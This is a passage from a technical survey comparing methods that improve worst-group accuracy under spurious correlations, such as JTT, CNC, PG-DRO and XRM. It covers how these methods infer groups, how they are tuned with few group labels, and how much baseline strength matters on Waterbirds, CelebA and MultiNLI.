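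Nadir and colleagues did not test CNC itself, and they got worse results with the contrastive adapter than Zhang and Ré did. Zhang and Ré reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a larger CLIP model whose representations are the same size as SpurCon's. SpurCon scores 0.2 points higher, but it uses 40 attribute labels and the bird species.

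## Replacing errors with learned group labels

JTT's error set on Waterbirds contains only about half of the minority photographs, and more than half of the set comes from the majority groups. Later methods try to improve on this by inferring the value of the spurious attribute for every training example, so that group DRO can use the inferred labels.

The main choice is where to get information about the attribute. It can come from the first model's representations, a condition that a spurious feature should violate, a second dataset with a different mix of groups, or examples that people have labelled.

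### Clustering the first model's representations

A network trained only on class labels tends to represent examples with different attribute values differently. GEORGE, a method from 2020, uses this tendency by splitting each class into clusters of examples with similar representations and running group DRO with the clusters as groups. It also chooses its settings by accuracy on the worst cluster, so it needs no group labels at all.

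GEORGE works well when the clusters are distinct. On Colored MNIST, Zhang and colleagues report 76.4% worst-group accuracy for it, slightly above JTT's 74.5%. On Waterbirds it reaches 76.2%, well below JTT, and on CelebA 54.9%, only seven points above ERM. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, attribute the difference to the features, because colour and shape are easy to separate in the digits but faces do not form such clean clusters.

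CNC clusters all the classes together, so one cluster can collect the photographs with a water background regardless of the bird. Zhang and colleagues also used the validation group labels to choose the first model, picking the one with the largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy, since a large gap suggests that the model relies on the spurious attribute. They then chose between clusters and plain predictions by the second model's worst-group validation accuracy. GEORGE does not use validation group labels this way, so CNC's 12-point lead on Waterbirds is not due to its contrastive loss alone.

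### Splitting the data to violate an invariance condition

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), from 2021, builds on invariant risk minimization, which looks for a representation on which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. An environment is a part of the data with its own mix of groups. A representation of the bird can satisfy this condition, but one of the background can't, because the best way to use the background depends on how often it matches the bird.

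EIIL takes a model trained with ERM and searches for the split of the training data under which that model most violates the condition. It then trains a second model on the resulting environments, usually with group DRO.

The usual measure of violation multiplies the model's output by a number *w* and asks how fast the loss in an environment changes at *w* = 1. With two classes, let *m_i* be the model's margin on example *i*, which is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. The example's contribution is

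$$d_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial w}\log\big(1+e^{-w m_i}\big)\Big|_{w=1} = -\frac{m_i}{1+e^{m_i}}$$

If *q_i* is the share of example *i* assigned to the first of two environments, the search maximizes

$$\Big(\sum_i q_i d_i\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_i (1-q_i)\, d_i\Big)^2$$

The two sums always add up to the same total, so their squares are largest when one environment has all the negative contributions and the other has all the positive ones. Correct predictions make negative contributions and errors make positive ones, so in this form the ideal split on a two-class task separates the first model's correct predictions from its errors, as JTT does. If the first model has memorized its training data, EIIL has nothing to split. In practice, the search may stop before it reaches the ideal split, and the assignments stay soft.

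EIIL's results are consistent with it using much the same information as JTT. Its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI is 70.9%, slightly below JTT's 72.6%. On Waterbirds, its published figures range from 77.2% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison to 87.3% in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, so a comparison with any single figure is unreliable.

How the second model is trained can matter more than how the training data is split into groups. Zhang and colleagues also tested predictive group invariance, which uses EIIL's environments but trains the second model to give similar predictions for same-class examples from different environments. It reached 51.0% on Waterbirds with random batches and 79.5% with batches balanced across the inferred groups, as in CNC.

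### Training a group predictor on labelled examples

The usual way of tuning JTT or CNC requires group labels on a validation set. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), from 2022, uses those labels as training data. It trains a network on the labelled validation examples and the unlabelled training examples to predict the spurious attribute, labels the training set with the predictions, and then runs group DRO.

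*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) lists SSA at 89.0% on Waterbirds and 76.6% on MultiNLI. Both figures are within two points of group DRO with true labels. SSA needs few labels. It still reaches 87.1% with 5% of the Waterbirds validation set, or about 60 photographs, of which only about seven would show a waterbird on land.

An accurate predictor can still produce inaccurate groups when the minority is rare. Suppose it identifies the background correctly in 95% of the photographs in every group. It would correctly label 175 of the 184 landbirds on water, but it would also mislabel 175 of the 3,498 landbirds on land as being on water, so half of the inferred minority group would be wrong.

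Ghosal and Li's method, PG-DRO, reduces this problem by keeping the predictor's probabilities instead of rounding them to a single group. Let *Q_ig* be the probability that example *i* belongs to group *g*, which is zero for groups of another class. The objective is

$$\max_{g}\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_{i} Q_{ig}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i Q_{ig}$$

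This is group DRO with the adjustment for small groups, except that an example can count partly towards two groups. If the predictor gives a landbird on a wooded shore a 60% chance of a water background, 0.6 of the image's loss counts towards landbirds on water and 0.4 towards landbirds on land. When every probability is 0 or 1, the objective is the same as group DRO's.

Ghosal and Li compared probabilities with hard labels from the same types of predictor. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

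| Data used to train the predictor | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, probabilities | CelebA, hard | CelebA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| 5% of validation set | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Validation set and unlabelled training set | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| 5% of validation set and unlabelled training set | 87.1% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
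| No group-labelled examples (zero-shot) | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |

Group probabilities did better than hard labels in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other. Also using the unlabelled training set raised accuracy with hard labels by about a point when the whole validation set was available, but it did not help PG-DRO. Using uncertain predictions more carefully can therefore remove some of the apparent need for better ones.

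On MultiNLI, PG-DRO reached 78.9% and group DRO with true labels reached 77.5%. With standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.2 points, the two are about equal. MultiNLI is an artificial test of group prediction, though, because the attribute is the presence of one of four words. Once someone has identified the attribute, a text search can label every training pair exactly.

The labelled examples can come from outside the dataset. Yang and colleagues' method, Concept DRO, uses 100 images generated from prompts such as "A photo of bamboo trees" and "A photo of ocean". It trains a linear classifier to separate the land images from the water images in the first model's representations. It then scores each bird photograph by its similarity to the classifier's land direction, splits the scores into two clusters, and runs group DRO on the inferred groups. This gave 88.8% on Waterbirds without any group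 labels on bird photographs, but writing the prompts required knowing which backgrounds the dataset contains.

### Comparing two datasets

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, infer the attribute from a change in its link with the class. Their method, GIC, needs a comparison dataset with a different mix of groups. It trains a classifier on existing representations to output an attribute value *ŷ_s*, using the objective

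$$\min_{w}\; H\big(y,\hat y_s\big)\;-\;\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat y_s)\;\big\|\;P_{\text{comp}}(y\mid\hat y_s)\Big)$$

The cross-entropy *H* is low when the inferred attribute correlates with the class in the training data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much this correlation differs between the training and comparison data, and *γ* sets its weight. With *γ* = 0, GIC just trains another classifier for the class label.

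On Waterbirds, the validation set can serve as the comparison data. Of the photographs with a water background, 85% show waterbirds in the training set, but only 22% do in the validation set. If *ŷ_s* follows the background, the divergence is therefore large, averaging about 0.37 over the training photographs. If *ŷ_s* follows the bird perfectly, it is zero, because a bird that looks like a waterbird is a waterbird in both sets. So the second term pushes the classifier away from the bird and towards the background.

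GIC can also use unlabelled comparison data, by comparing the representations instead of the class labels. This lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only slightly, from 86.3% to 85.4%. If no second dataset is available, one can create the comparison data by resampling the training set, for example by drawing more heavily from the first model's errors. GIC needs no group labels to infer the groups, but Han and Zou used validation group labels to decide when to stop training.

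Waterbirds suits GIC unusually well because its validation set has balanced backgrounds. Ordinary validation data have nearly the same mix of groups as the training data, so the second term provides little signal. Han and Zou report that GIC also works on CelebA and CivilComments, where the two mixes are very similar, so even a small difference may be enough.

### Evidence and trees

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, add a measure of uncertainty to the first model's errors. They retrain the last layer of an ERM network to output a non-negative amount of evidence *e_k* for each of the *K* classes. From the evidence they compute

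$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1,\qquad S=\sum_k \alpha_k,\qquad \hat p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

Here *p̂_k* is the predicted probability of class *k*, and *u* is the uncertainty. Evidence of 8 and 0 for two classes gives probabilities of 90% and 10% with an uncertainty of 0.2. Evidence of 89 and 9 gives the same probabilities with an uncertainty of 0.02. Training includes a penalty that discourages unnecessary evidence.

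A second stage retrains the last layer on half of the validation set, drawing equally from each class. Correctly classified examples get a weight of 1, and errors get *u*. Since *S* can't be smaller than *K*, *u* never exceeds 1, so the published formula can only reduce the weight of errors relative to correct predictions. Ye and colleagues, however, describe it as upweighting the errors in proportion to their uncertainty.

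Evidential Alignment reaches 92.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.9% for deep feature reweighting, which uses group labels. The validation set's balanced backgrounds can explain most of Evidential Alignment's result, because they mean that drawing equally from each class also balances the four groups. On CelebA, where the validation set is skewed like the training set, Evidential Alignment reaches 84.4%, compared with 88.3% for deep feature reweighting and 88.8% for CNC. Its 74.5% on MultiNLI is better evidence for the method, since deep feature reweighting reaches only 70.8%.

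*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (June 2026) goes back to errors but trains the network to predict them. Its method, the neural classification tree, works in rounds:

1. Train a network with one output for each class.
2. Split each class into an "easy" branch for the examples that the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest.
3. Add an output for each branch, and train the network to predict the branches.
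4. Repeat if a further split doesn't hurt accuracy on the worst inferred group.

If *ℓ* is an example's current branch number and *d* is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the new number is 2*ℓ* + *d*. With landbirds starting at 0 and waterbirds at 1, a waterbird the network misclassifies in the first round moves to branch 3, and one it classifies correctly moves to branch 2. At test time, a prediction of branch 2 or 3 counts as "waterbird", and the branch number also shows which inferred group the network assigned the photograph to.

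After one split on Waterbirds, the hard branches contained 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land, compared with 37% and 88%, respectively, in JTT's error set. The hard branches also include more majority photographs. If the same rates hold in the training set and all other majority photographs end up in the hard branches, about a third of the photographs there are from minority groups, compared with 46% of JTT's error set.

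The tree reaches a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without using group labels for training or tuning. It has not yet been applied to language data.

### Choosing between the methods

The table gives worst-group accuracy. "Tuning" means that the method uses validation group labels only to choose settings.

| Method | Source of the groups | Group labels used | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
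|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | First model's errors | Validation, tuning | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| GEORGE | Clusters within each class | None | 76.2% | Not reported |
| CNC | Clusters across all classes | Validation, tuning | 88.5% | Not reported |
| EIIL | Split that violates invariance | Validation, tuning | 77.2–87.3% | 70.9% |
| SSA | Predictor, hard labels | Validation, training and tuning | 89.0% | 76.6% |
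| PG-DRO | Predictor, probabilities | Validation, training and tuning | 91.0% | 78.9% |
| Concept DRO | Generated images of the attribute | None | 88.8% | Not reported |
| GIC with Mixup | Comparison of two datasets | Validation, tuning | 86.3% | Not reported |
| Evidential Alignment | Errors and uncertainty | None | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| Neural classification tree | Repeated splits by error | None | 88.0% | Not reported |
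| Group DRO | True labels | Training and validation | 90.7% | 77.5% |

When a group-labelled validation set is available, the best-supported choice is a predictor that outputs probabilities. It has the highest MultiNLI score in the table, and its comparison with hard labels kept the rest of the method the same. When the spurious attribute is known but there are no labels for it, generated examples are a low-effort alternative for images. Clusters, comparison data and trees are more useful when the attribute is unknown.

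### How much the quality of the groups matters

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of bad group labels on Colored MNIST. They replaced each training digit's true colour label with a random one with probability *p*. They then ran CNC's second stage on these labels, and JTT's second stage on the digits whose colour label did not match their class. The last column of the table estimates how many of the mismatched digits really were minority examples, assuming that the random labels were drawn evenly from the five colours.

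| Probability of a random label (*p*) | CNC, worst group | JTT, worst group | True minority share of inferred minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% | 78.4% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 76.5% | 70.2% | 38% |
| 0.10 | 61.3% | 53.8% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 53.2% | 43.6% | 2% |

Both methods lose a lot of accuracy, but CNC stays ahead at every noise level. Its lead at the two highest levels is uncertain, because the standard deviations there are between 6 and 7 points.

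The results on Waterbirds and CelebA seem to conflict with this. CNC's first model inferred the attribute with only 94.7% accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA, yet replacing its guesses with the true labels raised worst-group accuracy by just 1.6 points on Waterbirds, to 90.1%, and 0.4 points on CelebA, to 89.2%.

The two findings are compatible because the same error rate does far more damage when the minority is rarer. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* gives a formula for the share of true minority examples in an inferred minority when there are two classes and two attribute values:

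$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

Here *ρ* is the fraction of the data in which the attribute matches the class, and *ε* is the error rate of the inferred attribute, assumed to be the same in every group. On Waterbirds, with *ρ* = 0.95 and *ε* = 0.053, 48% of the examples inferred to be in minority groups are labeled correctly. On Colored MNIST, minority digits make up 0.5% of the data, so assigning random labels to 1% of the digits lowers this share to 38%. The inferred labels on Waterbirds are therefore comparable to slightly less than 1% noise on Colored MNIST, not to 5% or 25%.

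CNC's ordinary result on Colored MNIST is consistent with this interpretation. It scored 77.4% with groups inferred by its own first model, which is between its scores with true labels and with 1% noise.

The even-error assumption is a weak point in the Waterbirds estimate, because a model that copied the class labels would score about as well as CNC's first model. CNC's final accuracy is better evidence that its inferred groups are good.

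Rarity doesn't fully explain the CelebA result, and the type of mistake probably matters too. If the 16% of wrong guesses were spread evenly, only about a quarter of the inferred blond men would be men, yet true labels add just 0.4 points. Han and Zou found that 91.7% of the CelebA images GIC assigned to the wrong gender were of short-haired women labelled as men. Contrasting a short-haired blond woman with a long-haired one can still teach a network to ignore some of the features that go with gender, whereas a randomly chosen label carries no information about those features.

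In later experiments, better groups mostly help. Han and Zou tested four second-stage methods, changing only the source of the groups for each. The methods were group DRO, deleting examples until the groups are the same size, repeating examples, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images to break the link between attribute and class. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, then CelebA.

| Source of the groups | Group DRO | Deleting examples | Repeating examples | Mixup |
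|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM predictions | 75.6%, 77.2% | 79.4%, 78.5% | 83.8%, 81.5% | 82.1%, 80.6% |
| EIIL | 77.2%, 81.7% | 81.9%, 82.8% | 81.3%, 84.8% | 85.7%, 84.9% |
| GIC | 80.2%, 82.1% | 83.5%, 86.1% | 84.1%, 87.2% | 86.3%, 89.4% |

GIC's groups gave the best result in all eight comparisons. On CelebA, they improved on ERM predictions by 4.9 to 8.8 points. On Waterbirds, the gain was over 4 points with three of the second stages but only 0.3 with repetition, the method closest to JTT. The second stage mattered at least as much on Waterbirds, where results with the same ERM groups ranged from 75.6% to 83.8%. CNC's 88.5% is higher than any Waterbirds result in the table, although CNC also infers its groups from an ERM model.

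Han and Zou also suggest that Mixup can work better with GIC's groups than with true labels, because when GIC makes mistakes, it groups together people who look alike. Their results give this little support. Mixup did better with true labels on three of the four datasets, including Waterbirds (89.2% vs. 86.3%), and did better with GIC's groups only on CelebA, by 0.1 points.

Training with poorly inferred groups can give worse results than training with no groups. Yang and colleagues tested less and less specific prompts for the Waterbirds backgrounds in their image generator. Prompts that named the right kinds of forest and water gave 88.5%, prompts for bird habitats gave 80.1%, and prompts for a plain land or water background gave 53.1%, below the 62.6% they list for ERM. Part of the drop may come from tuning, because Concept DRO also uses the inferred groups to choose which version of the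 model to keep.

When they gave CNC their better inferred groups, it reached 86.2% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA, which is 2.5 and 1.2 points below its results with true labels (88.7% and 88.4%). These gaps are somewhat larger than the ones Zhang and colleagues found, but small compared with the gain over ERM.

Better groups should help most on MultiNLI, because JTT's error set there consists mostly of hard sentence pairs with no negation word. SSA, which replaces the errors with a trained predictor, does score much higher than JTT, at 76.6% compared with 72.6%. But SSA also replaces upweighting with group DRO, and that change alone can make a large difference. With true group labels, group DRO beat equal sampling on MultiNLI by about 13 points.

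## Tuning with few or no group labels

JTT and CNC need no group labels on the training set, but they use them on the validation set to choose settings. If the validation set has none either, the obvious substitute is to tune for average accuracy, which loses most of the methods' benefit.

### What the validation labels decide

The table lists the main choices that Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues searched over.

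| Choice | JTT | CNC |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint on the first model | Three pairs of learning rate and weight decay for images | Ordinary ERM, strong weight decay or few epochs |
| Length of the first stage | 40, 50 or 60 epochs on Waterbirds, 1 or 2 elsewhere | Part of the choice above |
| Group proxy | Errors only | Predictions or clusters |
| Second-stage settings | Upweight factor of 20, 50 or 100 for images, and 4, 5 or 6 for text | Temperature of 0.05 or 0.1, contrastive weight of 0.5 or 0.75, number of batches per update |
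| Second model's learning rate and weight decay | Same pair as the first model | Four combinations on Waterbirds and CelebA |
| Epoch to keep | Any | Any |

Liu and colleagues judge every JTT setting by the second model's accuracy, so comparing two first models requires training a second model on the errors of each.

CNC uses the group labels to pick the first model by its gap between average and worst-group accuracy, to choose between predictions and clusters, and to tune the second model and decide when to stop training it.

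The gap rule takes little compute because it needs no second model. It would also have chosen correctly between the two Waterbirds models that Sagawa and colleagues trained with ERM. The fully trained network, whose error set would be empty, had a gap of 37 points on test photographs, while the network with strong weight decay had a gap of 62 points even on its own training set.

### Tuning for average accuracy

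Liu and colleagues repeated their tuning with average validation accuracy as the criterion. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

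When JTT is tuned for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy drops by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. It then falls below an ERM model tuned for worst-group accuracy, which reaches 72.6% and 47.2%. Tuning for average accuracy favours settings where the model still relies on the spurious attribute. The JTT model with the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds has a lower average accuracy than ERM, so tuning for average accuracy would rule it out.

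Liu and colleagues also found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker weight decay and longer training. In JTT, both models use the same weight decay, so weaker decay probably makes the first model's error set worse too.

Idrissi and colleagues ran the same test on seven methods with their own code. Without validation group labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, fell by 19.7 points, from 74.1% to 54.4%. The average for ordinary training (ERM) fell by 15.6 points to 57.9%, leaving it above JTT.

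Group DRO fell by 14.9 points to 65.6%, although it still had a group label for every training example. ERM with group labels only on the validation set reached 73.5%, so in this comparison labels on the small validation set helped more than labels on the whole training set.

### How few labels are enough

Liu and colleagues then kept worst-group accuracy as the criterion but shrank the validation set.

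| Share of validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

JTT does as well when tuned on one tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, about 119 photographs, as on all 1,199. With one twentieth, its accuracy falls by about 11 points. The paper's caption mistakenly attributes this drop to CelebA, where accuracy rose slightly and one twentieth of the validation set is still 993 images.

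The count in the smallest group matters most. If the reduced sets keep the original proportions, 119 Waterbirds photographs include about 13 waterbirds on land, and 60 include about seven. At a true accuracy of 87%, an estimate from 13 photographs has a standard error of 9 points, and one from seven has a standard error of 13. Even the larger sample can only separate good settings from clearly bad ones. The near-perfect result at one tenth may be partly luck, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much results vary across random subsets.

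The figure of 119 also depends on the Waterbirds validation set having balanced backgrounds. With the training set's proportions, one would have to label about 1,100 random photographs to find 13 waterbirds on land.

Since the class labels are already known, one can sample each class separately to reduce the number of group labels needed. About one waterbird in twenty is on land, so labelling the backgrounds of 260 waterbirds should turn up about 13 on land. Labelling the backgrounds of 260 landbirds should turn up about 13 on water. The total is 520 labels, less than half as many as with random sampling, and the majority groups need no extra labels.

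A very small set of group labels may be more useful for training than for tuning. On Waterbirds, SSA trained a group predictor on 5% of the validation set and reached 87.1%, while JTT used a set of the same size for tuning and reached 76.0%.

### Choosing by worst-class accuracy

Class labels are always available, so one can keep the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues compared this rule with others for deciding when to stop training. They trained many methods on six datasets and measured how far each rule's worst-group test accuracy fell below that of an oracle that always picked the best stopping point.

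| Stopping rule | CelebA | CivilComments | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −3.2 | −1.8 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | −4.4 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| Smallest difference between class accuracies | −6.1 | −4.1 | −2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | −18.6 | −13.7 | −15.0 |

The rule recovers most of what overall accuracy loses, at no labelling cost. But the six datasets do not include Waterbirds or MultiNLI, and there is reason to expect less from it there. The accuracy of a class is a weighted average over its groups:

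$$\text{Acc}(y) = \sum_a P(a \mid y)\,\text{Acc}(a, y)$$

Each group is weighted by its share of the class, so a rare group hardly affects the result. In CelebA, men make up 5.7% of blond people. The group accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for ERM, weighted by the training set's proportions, give an accuracy of about 87% for the blond class and 97% for the other class. The rule therefore favours models that predict "blond" more often, which helps blond men even though their own accuracy contributes little to the score.

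On MultiNLI, the same calculation identifies the wrong class. ERM's class accuracies come to about 80% for contradiction, 81% for neutral and 86% for entailment. Contradiction is therefore the worst class, but the worst group is neutral pairs with a negation word. A model could raise its worst-class accuracy by predicting "contradiction" more often, which would lower accuracy on the worst group.

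On Waterbirds, the outcome depends on the validation set's group proportions. If they matched the training set's, a classifier that used only the background would score 95% on both classes, and the rule would not reveal the problem. In the actual validation set, the backgrounds are balanced within each class, so the same classifier would score 50% on both. This balance supplies group information that an ordinary validation set would lack.

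Deep feature reweighting, which retrains a network's last layer on the validation set, shows how much that set's makeup can matter. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the method balanced only the classes and used no group labels. It reached 89.0% on Waterbirds but 73.7% on CelebA, where the validation set is skewed.

JTT did poorly in that benchmark when worst-class accuracy selected its settings:

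| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% |

The selection rule probably doesn't explain all of this. Yang and colleagues report that selecting by worst-class accuracy, which needs no validation group labels, instead of worst-group accuracy lowered performance by less than two points on average across their methods. They also tried only 16 random combinations of settings per method, and JTT has more settings to tune than ERM. Still, these results don't support tuning JTT by worst-class accuracy alone.

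### Inferring groups on the validation set

A more ambitious approach infers groups for the validation examples too, and tunes for the worst inferred group. *Boosting worst-group accuracy without group annotations* (Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang, 2021) introduces a method that needs no group labels for training or validation, and reports that it recovers the worst-group performance of methods that use the true groups.

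*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) introduces uLA, which uses the predictions of a self-supervised network, pretrained on images without class labels, as a proxy for the spurious attribute. Because this network stays fixed, the same proxy can divide the validation set into groups, and accuracy across these inferred groups then guides the choice of hyperparameters and when to stop training. This would be harder with LfF, because its biased model keeps changing during training.

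For the second model, uLA uses logit adjustment. In its usual form, this method adds a correction to the network's output for each class *y* during training and removes it at test time:

$$\text{output}_y(x) + \log \hat{P}(y \mid \hat a)$$

Here *â* is the inferred attribute, and the probability comes from counts in the training data. If the proxy matched the Waterbirds backgrounds exactly, the correction on a land background would put "waterbird" 4.1 units behind "landbird". To classify a waterbird on land correctly, the network has to overcome this gap using the bird itself. The correction already gives nearly the right answer for a landbird on land, so the photograph adds little to the loss. Learning the link between background and class no longer reduces the loss, because the correction supplies that link.

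Cross-risk minimization (XRM), from Pezeshki and colleagues, returns to using a model's errors, but avoids the problem that a fully trained model makes none on its training data. It trains two networks, each on a random half of the training data, so every example is new to one of them. When a network confidently misclassifies an example from the other half, XRM tends to replace that example's label with the wrong prediction when training the other network. This makes both networks rely more heavily on the easy cue.

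XRM chooses the settings for this stage by the number of labels replaced, taking more replacements as a sign of stronger bias. It then assigns each example to a group based on whether its class label agrees with the prediction of a network that did not train on it. The two networks can assign validation examples to groups in the same way, so group DRO can be both trained and tuned on inferred groups.

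*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for XRM with group DRO and places it among the methods that use no group labels.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| CNC | Validation | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |

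On these figures, XRM does almost as well as CNC and beats JTT on all three datasets. The results come from different papers with different searches, so leads of a point or two mean little, but the eight-point lead over JTT on CelebA is harder to attribute to those differences.

If the proxy used to infer groups misses the spurious attribute, it does so in both the training and validation data. The validation score can then be high even when accuracy on the true worst group is low. Tuning with true group labels would avoid this.

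### Recent methods often use more labels

ProME itself, from August 2026, learns its representation without training group labels, but it relies on validation group labels more heavily than JTT does. It starts with a short period of ordinary training and computes a prototype *μ* for each class, the rescaled average of that class's representations. Each training example then gets a margin:

$$s(x, y) = \cos\big(z(x), \mu_y\big) - \cos\big(z(x), \mu_{1-y}\big)$$

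Here *z*(*x*) is the example's representation. A low margin means the example resembles the other class almost as much as its own, or more. ProME splits the training data at the median margin and trains the network to perform similarly on both halves.

Splitting the data in half by margin separates the groups only coarsely. The Waterbirds training set has only 240 minority photographs, so even a perfect ranking would leave the low-margin half 90% majority. Wang and colleagues report a minority share of 68% in the low-margin part, which is only possible in data with more balanced backgrounds, such as the test set.

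ProME then saves several versions of the network. For each one, it freezes the representation, trains a new last layer on validation data with every group weighted equally, and measures worst-group accuracy on the validation set. It keeps the version with the highest score. Because ProME trains and scores each last layer on the same examples, this score is likely to be too high.

ProME's final accuracies are 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. Most of the Waterbirds result comes from retraining the last layer. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the first stage, whose worst-group accuracies ranged from 69.0% to 81.2%. Retraining the last layer brought all four to between 90.3% and 91.6%, including one with no penalty for performing differently on the two halves. Deep feature reweighting reaches 92.9% on Waterbirds with an ordinary ERM network, 0.2 points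 below ProME. On CivilComments it reaches 70.1%, 8.6 points below ProME.

Another of their experiments separates the value of the labels from the value of fresh examples. They kept ProME's representation and trained the last layer on group-balanced data from either the training set or the validation set. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images compared with 56 in Waterbirds, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. Group-labelled examples that the network has not fitted are especially valuable when the minority group is tiny.

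Some recent methods also assume group labels on the training set. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, from November 2025, computes the average representation of every group during training and adds its penalty to a worst-group loss. Both steps require each example's group label. Its scores of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, and its high score on MultiNLI, are therefore not directly comparable with those of JTT or CNC.

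Baseline results can also change with the labels available. That paper lists group DRO at 89.0% on CelebA, citing Yang and colleagues' benchmark. In the version of the benchmark without attribute labels, group DRO can balance only classes and reaches 68.3%.

### A tuning order and its cost

For someone who can name the spurious attribute, the evidence supports the following order:

1. Label the attribute on held-out examples, class by class, until every group has at least a dozen. Several dozen would be much safer.
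2. Train a few first models with ERM: one with ordinary settings, one with strong weight decay, and one that stops early. Save each at several epochs.
3. Keep the first model with the largest gap between average and worst-group validation accuracy.
4. Hold it fixed and tune the second stage, starting with the upweight factor for JTT or the temperature and contrastive weight for CNC. Keep the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy.
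5. Retrain the best two or three settings with new random seeds, since a small validation group can make a mediocre setting look good.
6. Go back to the other first models only if the second model fails to beat an ERM model tuned with the same labels.

Steps 2 and 3 apply CNC's gap rule to JTT, a combination that neither paper tested. The aim is to reduce the compute spent on tuning. JTT's full Waterbirds search trains 27 second models, one for each combination of three learning rate and weight decay pairs, three first-stage lengths and three upweight factors. If every error set were the size of the reconstructed one, repeating its examples would make an epoch 2.0, 3.6 or 6.3 times as long, depending on the upweight factor.

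At 300 epochs per second model, the full search takes as much computation as about 108 ordinary ERM runs. Choosing the first model by its gap and then trying the three upweight factors takes about 13 runs' worth, not counting the repeats in step 5. Tuning ERM over the same three pairs takes three runs.

A thorough random search takes no less compute. Idrissi and colleagues ran 50 hyperparameter combinations five times each, or 250 runs for each method and dataset. In their measurements, JTT also took 1.9 times as long per epoch as ERM.

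For CNC, a full grid over temperature, contrastive weight, learning rate and weight decay has 16 combinations on both Waterbirds and CelebA. The second stage alone would take 29 hours on Waterbirds and three weeks on CelebA, based on the training times Zhang and colleagues report for one GPU. Fixing the learning rate and weight decay at their published values leaves four combinations, which would take about 7 hours on Waterbirds and 5 days on CelebA.

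If nobody can name the attribute, the first step is impossible, and XRM has the best published results among the alternatives here. Worst-class accuracy requires no group labels and is a reasonable fallback when the group at risk belongs to a rare class, as blond men do in CelebA, but it is a poor guide when the classes are balanced, as in MultiNLI.

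## Checking the gain against simpler methods

A two-stage method such as JTT or CNC deserves credit only for its improvement over simpler methods that use the same validation labels. The comparison should include ERM with an equally thorough hyperparameter search, ERM with class balancing, and a method that retrains only the last layer of an ERM network.

### How strong is ERM on Waterbirds?

Published figures for ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds differ by more than 20 points, even though the papers all fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50.

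| Source | ERM | JTT in the same comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 62.6% | 83.8% | 21.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1% | 71.2% | 2.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 86.7% | 14.1 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 85.6% | 0.1 |

In three of the four rows, JTT's accuracy varies by only three points, so the gain ranges from 0.1 to 21.2 mostly because the ERM baseline changes.

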